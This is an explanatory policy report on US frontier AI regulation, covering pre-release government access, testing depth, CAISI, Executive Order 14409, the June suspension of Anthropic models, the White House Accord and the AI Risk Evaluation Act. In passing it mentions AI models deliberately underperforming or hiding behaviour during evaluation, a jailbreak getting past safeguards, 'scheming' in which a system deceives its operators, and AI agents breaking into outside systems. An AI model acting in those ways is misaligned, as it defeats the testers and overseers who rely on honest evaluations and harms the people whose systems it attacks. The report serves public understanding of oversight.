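# Pre-release government access, AI safety bodies and civil penalties in frontier AI law

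## What these laws try to do, and the terms they use

Frontier AI laws set rules for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules differ most in who may see a finished model before its release, who may stop the release, and what happens if the developer refuses to cooperate.

As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States answers any part of that. Six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September, but it relies largely on internal and external auditors. Congress has many bills and discussion drafts, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which of their core ideas could make it into a final law once Democrats take control in January. Several states and foreign governments have already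 passed laws. These texts set different boundaries and often use different names for them, so comparing them requires a common vocabulary.

### Models, developers and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. A frontier developer is a company that trains or significantly extends such a model. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer.

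President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cautions that these terms are not synonyms, so the same model can fall under one law and outside another.

Release means making a model available to outside customers or the public. Internal use means the developer's own use of the model, for instance to write code or run experiments, and can begin well before release. In the opening case, the model may already be in use inside the company when the month starts. As Brundage and colleagues note, some developers may keep a dangerous system in-house permanently, and a law whose duties begin at release would never apply to it.

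Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

### Where the line falls

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an early frontier AI bill, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Legislators have mostly considered thresholds based on training compute, capability or revenue.

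Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is 10^25 operations, and the usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the reasons for choosing compute. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, it is fairly easy to define and measure, and the biggest training runs cost so much that small developers fall outside the rule automatically. Developers can also estimate the figure before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply.

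Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a less reliable one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links the appeal of compute thresholds to a period when most progress came from scaling up initial training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can now reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use far more compute while the model is answering. It found no regime that attaches a duty to that last kind of compute. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, and at that pace a run ten times larger than today's becomes ordinary in about twenty months. It also notes that regulators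 rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent way to check them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had pushed the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Outsiders probably know too little about recent training runs to place it, and that lack of information makes a numerical threshold hard to enforce.

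A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, for example how well it finds security flaws in software. It is the closest of the three to the risk itself, which is why Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability. But nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, so a duty that begins before or during training cannot depend on it. General tests can also miss a specialised model with poor overall scores and one dangerous skill.

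A revenue threshold selects companies rather than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Revenue is one way to define "large". Accountants already calculate it, and a revenue threshold exempts start-ups. But revenue doesn't measure what a company has built, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales yet could train a frontier model and fall below the threshold.

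Some bills use more than one threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's failed HB 286, which would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. This protects small firms, but a developer can avoid the full duties by staying below either threshold. The EU partly addresses this by letting its AI Office designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

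### The steps of access

Pre-release access means that a government body uses a model, or has its files, before the public can use it. The phrase covers very different arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort most of them by depth of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and weigh what each gives the tester against what it exposes.

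The shallowest form of access is to documents: summaries of the training data, the standing instructions the model receives, the developer's own test results, and a list of safeguards. These help a tester interpret its other findings. If a model fails to answer a question about pathogens, the standing instructions may show whether it lacks the knowledge or was instructed to refuse. With full transcripts of internal tests, the tester can check the developer's published claims. The developer risks exposing its trade secrets and, if the documents leak, may give attackers a description of its weak points. A tester with only documents also depends on what the developer chose to measure.

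Testing a model through an interface removes some of that dependence. The tester sends its own questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This can expose dangerous capabilities and ways around the safeguards at little security risk. But a clean result gives little confidence that the model has no such problems, because no sample of questions comes close to covering everything a user might type.

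With safeguards removed, the tester works with a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. The tester then measures what the model could do if its safeguards later failed. This version is hazardous, so the developer has to trust the tester with it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using it to help with a cyberattack.

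Testers can still get deeper technical access through the developer's servers. They may retrain the model on their own data or read its internal activity while it runs. These methods can uncover hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance that questioning the model misses, but they also make the model easier to reverse-engineer. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not piloted the fullest version of this access on any model with unpublished weights.

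The last step is to give the tester a copy of the model's weights. The tester can then run any experiment on its own machines, for as long as it likes, without the developer watching or limiting the work. Deep access on the developer's servers can provide much of the same technical insight, so holding the weights mainly adds independence. It also creates a second place from which a thief can copy the model.

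The time available limits all of these. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is roughly the month in the opening case. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually reuse existing tools and find the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

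### Who may stop a release, and who does the checking

An access rule requires the developer to let a public body examine the model, but not to get that body's consent before release. Once the access period ends, the developer may release the model whatever the testers found, unless some other power prevents it. Under an approval rule, the developer may not sell the model until a public body approves it, so official inaction blocks the sale. The Trump administration considered something close to an approval rule in 2026, when its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June set up only voluntary access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes much further than Hassett and suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be authorised to train potentially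 risky frontier systems.

A power to block falls between access and approval. The developer may release by default, and the government must act, and usually give reasons, to prevent it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would create such a power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill Anthropic has pitched, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a release. In practice, a power to block differs from approval because the government carries the burden when the evidence is thin, as it usually will be with a new model.

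Even without a frontier AI statute, governments can also stop a model. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria.

Public testers or independent auditors can do the checking. Public testers are government bodies that run experiments on models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Independent auditors are private bodies that check a developer's safety practices, which can include its security, internal use of models and release decisions. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise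 and agility. They concede that auditing can slide into "rubber stamping" when developers choose and pay their auditors, as they say happened in finance before 2008. Both kinds of checker are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI.

### What refusal costs

A civil penalty is money owed to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty requires a conviction and can include prison for individuals. Prosecutors in the United States must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the government in a civil case generally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. Civil penalties are therefore easier to impose, but a company can pay one and continue as before.

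Legislators can set the amount of a civil penalty in four ways, which they can also combine. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue refuses a tester access for 30 days (all figures here are invented). Under a cap of $1 million per violation, it pays at most $1 million, provided the whole refusal counts as one violation. Under a penalty of $1 million per day, it owes $30 million, and the total keeps growing, which gives it a reason to grant access. A minimum penalty prevents a court from imposing a token amount, but it burdens small companies most. A penalty based on a share of turnover, meaning annual revenue, scales with the company, so one per cent here is $200 million. A laboratory with no sales would pay nothing unless the law adds a fixed sum, and the statute also has to specify whether it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group or of one subsidiary. Whether a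 penalty deters a developer depends on what the developer gains by refusing.

### Why act before release, and why not

The argument from irreversibility is strongest for published weights. Once people have downloaded the files, no order to the developer can bring them back, and anyone with modest skill can try to train the safeguards away. A later fine punishes the developer but leaves the model in circulation. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can withdraw that model, as Anthropic's suspension in June showed, but can't undo the damage done before then.

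Developers also know far more than regulators about what they have built. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a regulator investigating after an incident has the model's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, but needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn anything deeper. A duty to give access before release secures that cooperation while the developer still has an incentive to give it, because it wants to release the model on schedule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models either. If that is right, outside testing gives the state some of what the company knows and also produces knowledge that neither had.

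However, early government access delays release. Twenty business days is a long time in a market where rivals release constantly, and users lose a month of whatever good the model would have done. The developer must also assign staff to support the testers. Models keep changing in the last weeks before release, so the version tested may differ from the one customers receive. An approval rule makes all of these problems worse if the statute sets no deadline for an answer.

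The second worry is leaks. As more people get deep access, there are more chances for someone to steal a design, publish a way to bypass the filters or take know-how to a competitor. An evaluator who works with several companies may pass on know-how unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and testing on their own servers. That seems reasonable for access through an interface, but it is much less reassuring when developers hand over the weights, because testers can then run the model without going through the developer's servers.

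False assurance may be the hardest objection to meet, because better security does not address it. The public may mistake a hurried test that finds no danger for proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or its surrounding software changes. A developer may also satisfy every procedural duty without being safe. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* contends that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. If that is right, a developer could open its model to testers, publish its safety plan and file its reports on time, and still release a model with weak safeguards.

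## How the US government gets early access without a statute

Federal officials see some frontier models before the public does because the developers agree to show them. The practice has continued through a change of president and two changes to the testing body's name. Since June 2026 it has existed alongside export control, a blunter tool that led Anthropic to switch off two released models worldwide that month.

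### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required frontier developers to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, and it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not require developers to let officials use a model, and it gave officials no power to delay a release. It also built on promises the companies had already made. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that 15 companies made voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and that Apple joined them in July 2024.

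President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That ended its testing and reporting requirements, which Linklaters describes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. It did not cancel the government's testing agreements with companies, which were voluntary. The US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release.

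In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents this as a break with the past and complains of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The work changed less than the language, since CAISI kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. A few days earlier, Lutnick had described a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and added that "we're not going to regulate it", in remarks reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

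For almost a year, the administration showed little public interest in expanding this. Then Anthropic built Mythos and declined to release it publicly. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) names Mythos as the immediate catalyst and cites American reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was already testing it.

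Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites sources at the leading laboratories who said they were cooperating partly to get cyber-defence tools to defenders faster. It also reports that the laboratories saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". So the agreements were voluntary in law, but the companies had the possible consequences of refusing in mind when they signed them.

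### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House then tried to turn these separate deals into a system. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

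The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no threshold for training compute or revenue. It applies to a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models qualify. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the order. Developers could work out in advance whether a model would meet a compute threshold, but because this benchmark is secret, they can only ask the government while the model is still in development.

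A developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly select these partners, which are organisations that receive the model early to strengthen their own defences. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer two days and still be within the terms.

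The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in charge of designing the system. They consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It requires protection for the developer's secrets, but it doesn't specify whether officials work through an interface or hold the weights, which tests they run, or what happens if they find something alarming.

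On paper, a company that declines loses almost nothing. It pays no fine and can release its model whenever it likes, but it gives up its say in the joint choice of trusted partners and any early notice of whether its model is covered. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The order creates neither an approval rule nor an access rule, as the previous section used those terms, because it does not require developers to do anything. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless points to the "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary form, meaning the classified benchmark and the government-managed review window.

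Officials had 60 days to fill in the details. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day and agreed to it. The administration had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

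Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A source familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model as close to its launch-ready form as possible, and a mixed group of officials, not one agency, will run the review. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The developer's own employees may face limits on using it, so the framework may also restrict internal use.

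Models with published weights appear to be outside the framework, which is odd because the case for early testing is strongest for them. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those anyway. Nolan found smaller developers worried that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved".

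### CAISI's mandate and means

CAISI changed its name again under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most bills and commentary still use the older name.

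The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page hardly differs from the 2025 version. The centre is industry's main contact in government for testing, leads unclassified evaluations, assesses foreign systems and helps write voluntary standards. It must also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a testing body. The Commerce Department set it up without an Act of Congress, and it has no power to demand a model. A future secretary could reorganise it as Lutnick did. Several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would give it a statutory basis.

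The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The article calls the centre "tiny" and mentions staff departures, but NIST's page gives no headcount. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

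The public also learns less from CAISI than it used to. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models. The halt may not have been total, because in late November NIST's page still listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that appeared on 16 June. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others quoted in the article think proximity to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

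### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter of 3 August, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. They were criticizing the administration, but they were specific about the dates and order of events.

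The department used export controls, the rules that restrict which technology may go abroad. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the country. The directive cited a national security concern, but the department did not disclose what it was. Someone later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards.

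The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. To be sure of excluding every foreigner, the company disabled both models for all users worldwide within hours, including the Americans it could in theory have kept serving. Eighteen days of private negotiation followed. On 26 June the company restored Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls completely.

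The episode shows that the executive branch can take a frontier model out of use without a published standard or a prior hearing. Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because its licensing clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

But export control is aimed at foreigners, and the directive affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could keep its domestic customers under the same directive, so export control is an unreliable substitute for a power to block release inside the United States. The department also acted after both models were in use, and the directive would have achieved very little if their weights had been published.

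OpenAI had a milder experience the same month. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government" and that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recounts the exchange and argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It also argues that government approval has become a normal step before release. Altman mentioned a request but no threat, so the motive is an inference, though a reasonable one. It suggests what a company might risk by declining a voluntary review.

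### The senators' questions

The five senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) addressed their letter to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if needed.

The senators asked for several things a statute would normally contain. They asked what standard makes a model risky enough to restrict, which laws the administration would rely on, which agencies and officials decide, and whether independent experts may take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how an affected company receives notice, presents technical evidence and appeals. Another question was how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which was the issue in the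 Anthropic case.

The senators' seventh question was about changes to a model that officials request "formally or informally", including where a company faces an export control or other penalty if it refuses. They asked what law permits these requests and how officials record them. The letter does not establish that such requests took place, but if they did, the government has been influencing the design of commercial products without a public record.

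The remaining two questions are how the administration will avoid cutting off American and allied users, and whether its actions push buyers towards Chinese models. On the second, the senators wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, though that reflects what investors expected and doesn't show whether any customer switched.

The senators asked for answers by early September. A week after that deadline, the testing framework, which bears directly on the first question, was still secret. The senators could not compel answers because they belonged to the minority party.

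### The White House Accord

A run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems increased the pressure over the summer. The administration's next step moved away from government testing. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company promises to:

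1. run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems;
2. give an internal team the authority to check that those controls work and to fix problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the process and receive the reports.

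None of the four gives a public body access to a model before or after release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the White House apparently "went in the other direction" after the June order.

No court or agency can currently enforce the accord, because it is a statement of intent with no law behind it. It says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so a company can choose who examines it and what the examination involves.

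The accord could still matter indirectly in court. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by a model might cite the accord to argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor. The companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards also creates a legal risk, because competitors who coordinate can breach antitrust law. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

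Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on risks within 120 days, or by early February 2027. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, as saying after the first meeting that it had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. In November the Associated Press found that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The force may yet propose firmer requirements. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter includes the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

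### Self-regulation and its critics

The administration defends voluntary access mainly on economic and strategic grounds. Executive Order 14409 credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and Trump has warned against slowing the industry down while the country competes with China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary system is also quick to set up and update. Officials produced a testing framework in two months, and the NSA can adjust its benchmark as models improve without waiting for Congress.

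Existing law fills some of the remaining gaps. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under fraud and hacking statutes that long predate these models. Clayton expects further rules to come from dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed an industry-run regulator like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). These comparisons help the administration less than they seem to, because Congress gave financial regulators the power to inspect a firm's books and punish it, and the commission supervises the stockbrokers' body.

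Critics disagree about whether the current system is too weak or too strong. ARI objected in August that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

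Both complaints can be true. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline it, because developers have no fixed duties. But one that cooperates fully can still lose its market suddenly, for reasons it may not see in writing, because there are no fixed limits on what officials can do. The administration's best reply is that it reversed its use of its strongest power within three weeks. That is some evidence of restraint, but the next developer still has no standard to plan around.

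OpenAI signed the accord but has asked for more than it contains. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the company called in June for a binding national framework and mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI. There is reason to treat the request with some caution, since a large company may find such duties easier to bear than its smaller rivals would.

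The November midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and future committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, Democrats will be able to subpoena the testing framework and the records of the June directive.

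## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: testing as a condition of deployment

On 29 September 2025, eight months before the June order invited developers to submit models for testing, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced S. 2938, which would make testing compulsory. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from deploying a frontier model without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This requires less than government approval, although several commentators have described it that way.

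### Who would have to take part

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that paid for such a training run would have the same duties as OpenAI. The term "developer" also includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system. A firm that retrained a published model for its own customers might therefore qualify, depending on how "substantially" is interpreted, since the bill does not define it.

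The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, so changing the compute threshold would be about as hard as passing another statute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this process as a way to keep the threshold current as training methods improve. That seems optimistic, given how quickly compute thresholds go out of date.

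### What the department could demand

A covered developer must "participate in the program" and give the secretary, on request, whatever material the programme needs. The bill's examples are the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its design and training. This is the most extensive form of access, and a developer can't insist under the bill on testing on its own servers instead. The bill also doesn't limit how long the department may keep the weights or who may handle them, although general federal law on trade secrets would still apply.

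The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would have to offer classified testing and use red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. These teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. The tests should estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives its operators.

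The Act also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Testing one model in a laboratory cannot measure this, because the effect on jobs depends on how many employers adopt the model and what they use it for. The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", which describes a lot of ordinary faulty software.

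### Whether a model that tests badly may still be released

S. 2938 enforces government access with a severe sanction, but it does not require government approval before deployment. It bars deployment by anyone who is not "in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains the duties to participate and to hand over material. Neither duty depends on the test results. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the secretary no power to refuse a release. After testing, the developer receives a formal report on the risks, and the department develops "recommended" containment and mitigation measures. A developer that had met every request could release its model immediately, even if the report found that the model helps people build weapons.

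The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a duty to submit product information before deployment. That is closer to the Act's text than many press accounts were. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval".

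But the department could still delay a release. The bill doesn't define participation and sets no deadline for the tests, so officials could maintain that a developer has not participated until they finish, or they could keep asking for more material. The developer could challenge that in court, but if it had already released the model and lost, it could face a penalty of at least $1 million for each day since the release. Reason reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That misdescribes the secretary's formal powers, but it is a fair warning about what delay could do. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) found no regulatory oversight in the bill, but still called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty attached to the duty to provide information.

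The bill also has no separate effective date, so on a plain reading the bar on deployment would begin on the day of enactment, up to 90 days before the programme had to exist.

### What counts as deployment

Under the bill, to "deploy" a system is to release, sell or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer", including by publishing it as open source. A limited preview for a few outside partners, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 in June, would probably count. The definition is less clear about the most common commercial arrangement, in which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A developer could argue that the model never leaves its custody. But the phrase "otherwise provide access" suggests that the bill covers such models, and a court would probably agree, since excluding them would exempt most of the market.

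The bill does not count internal use as deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as a missed opportunity because a dangerous system could exist inside a company before the government knew about it. That is largely right, since no developer would have to announce a training run. However, the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who has taken steps to start a run, and the duty to answer requests doesn't depend on deployment, so an official who had heard about an unreleased model could probably ask for it.

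Anyone who violates either the participation duty or the deployment bar "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day". The bill sets no maximum, and the fine would apply to a developer that refused to hand over material even if it never released anything. The bill doesn't specify who imposes the fine, whether it is civil or criminal, or how a company could contest it.

### Why the Energy Department

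The requirement for classified testing suggests why the senators chose the Energy Department, though neither the bill nor their statements at its launch explain the choice. Much knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, and a tester without access to it can't judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. The Energy Department runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories and already has the clearances and computers. An earlier Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, cites 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and classified computing that helps maintain the nuclear stockpile.

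Other legislators want to use the same expertise for a narrower purpose. In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the ATOMIC Act, under which the laboratories would test models for nuclear-related security risks before public deployment, according to Deseret News (2026). In the announcement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office (2026), Maloy says the laboratories have "the world's leading nuclear security experts". This expertise is a good reason for the laboratories to run nuclear tests, but a weaker reason for them to test for cyberattack risks, where the NSA has a stronger claim, and it hardly applies to labour markets.

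The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique of a later draft with the same scheme, makes the fullest case against the Energy Department. It argues that the programme would duplicate CAISI, which already works with developers, and that Congress would be ordering a new testing operation within 90 days without funding it. The funding objection is hard to answer, but the duplication objection is less persuasive because the department has far more staff and computing power than CAISI.

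The foundation's larger worry is theft. It lists 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014, the Russian SolarWinds operation of 2020, and a breach in July 2025 at a Kansas City plant that makes nuclear-weapon parts. By the foundation's own account, SolarWinds reached business networks, where the department would not keep its most sensitive secrets. But S. 2938 calls for classified testing without requiring classified storage for the weights.

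### The plan for permanent oversight

The sponsors designed the programme partly as research for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and any new agency or funding needed. If the department took the full 90 days to open the programme, its first plan would draw on about nine months of testing.

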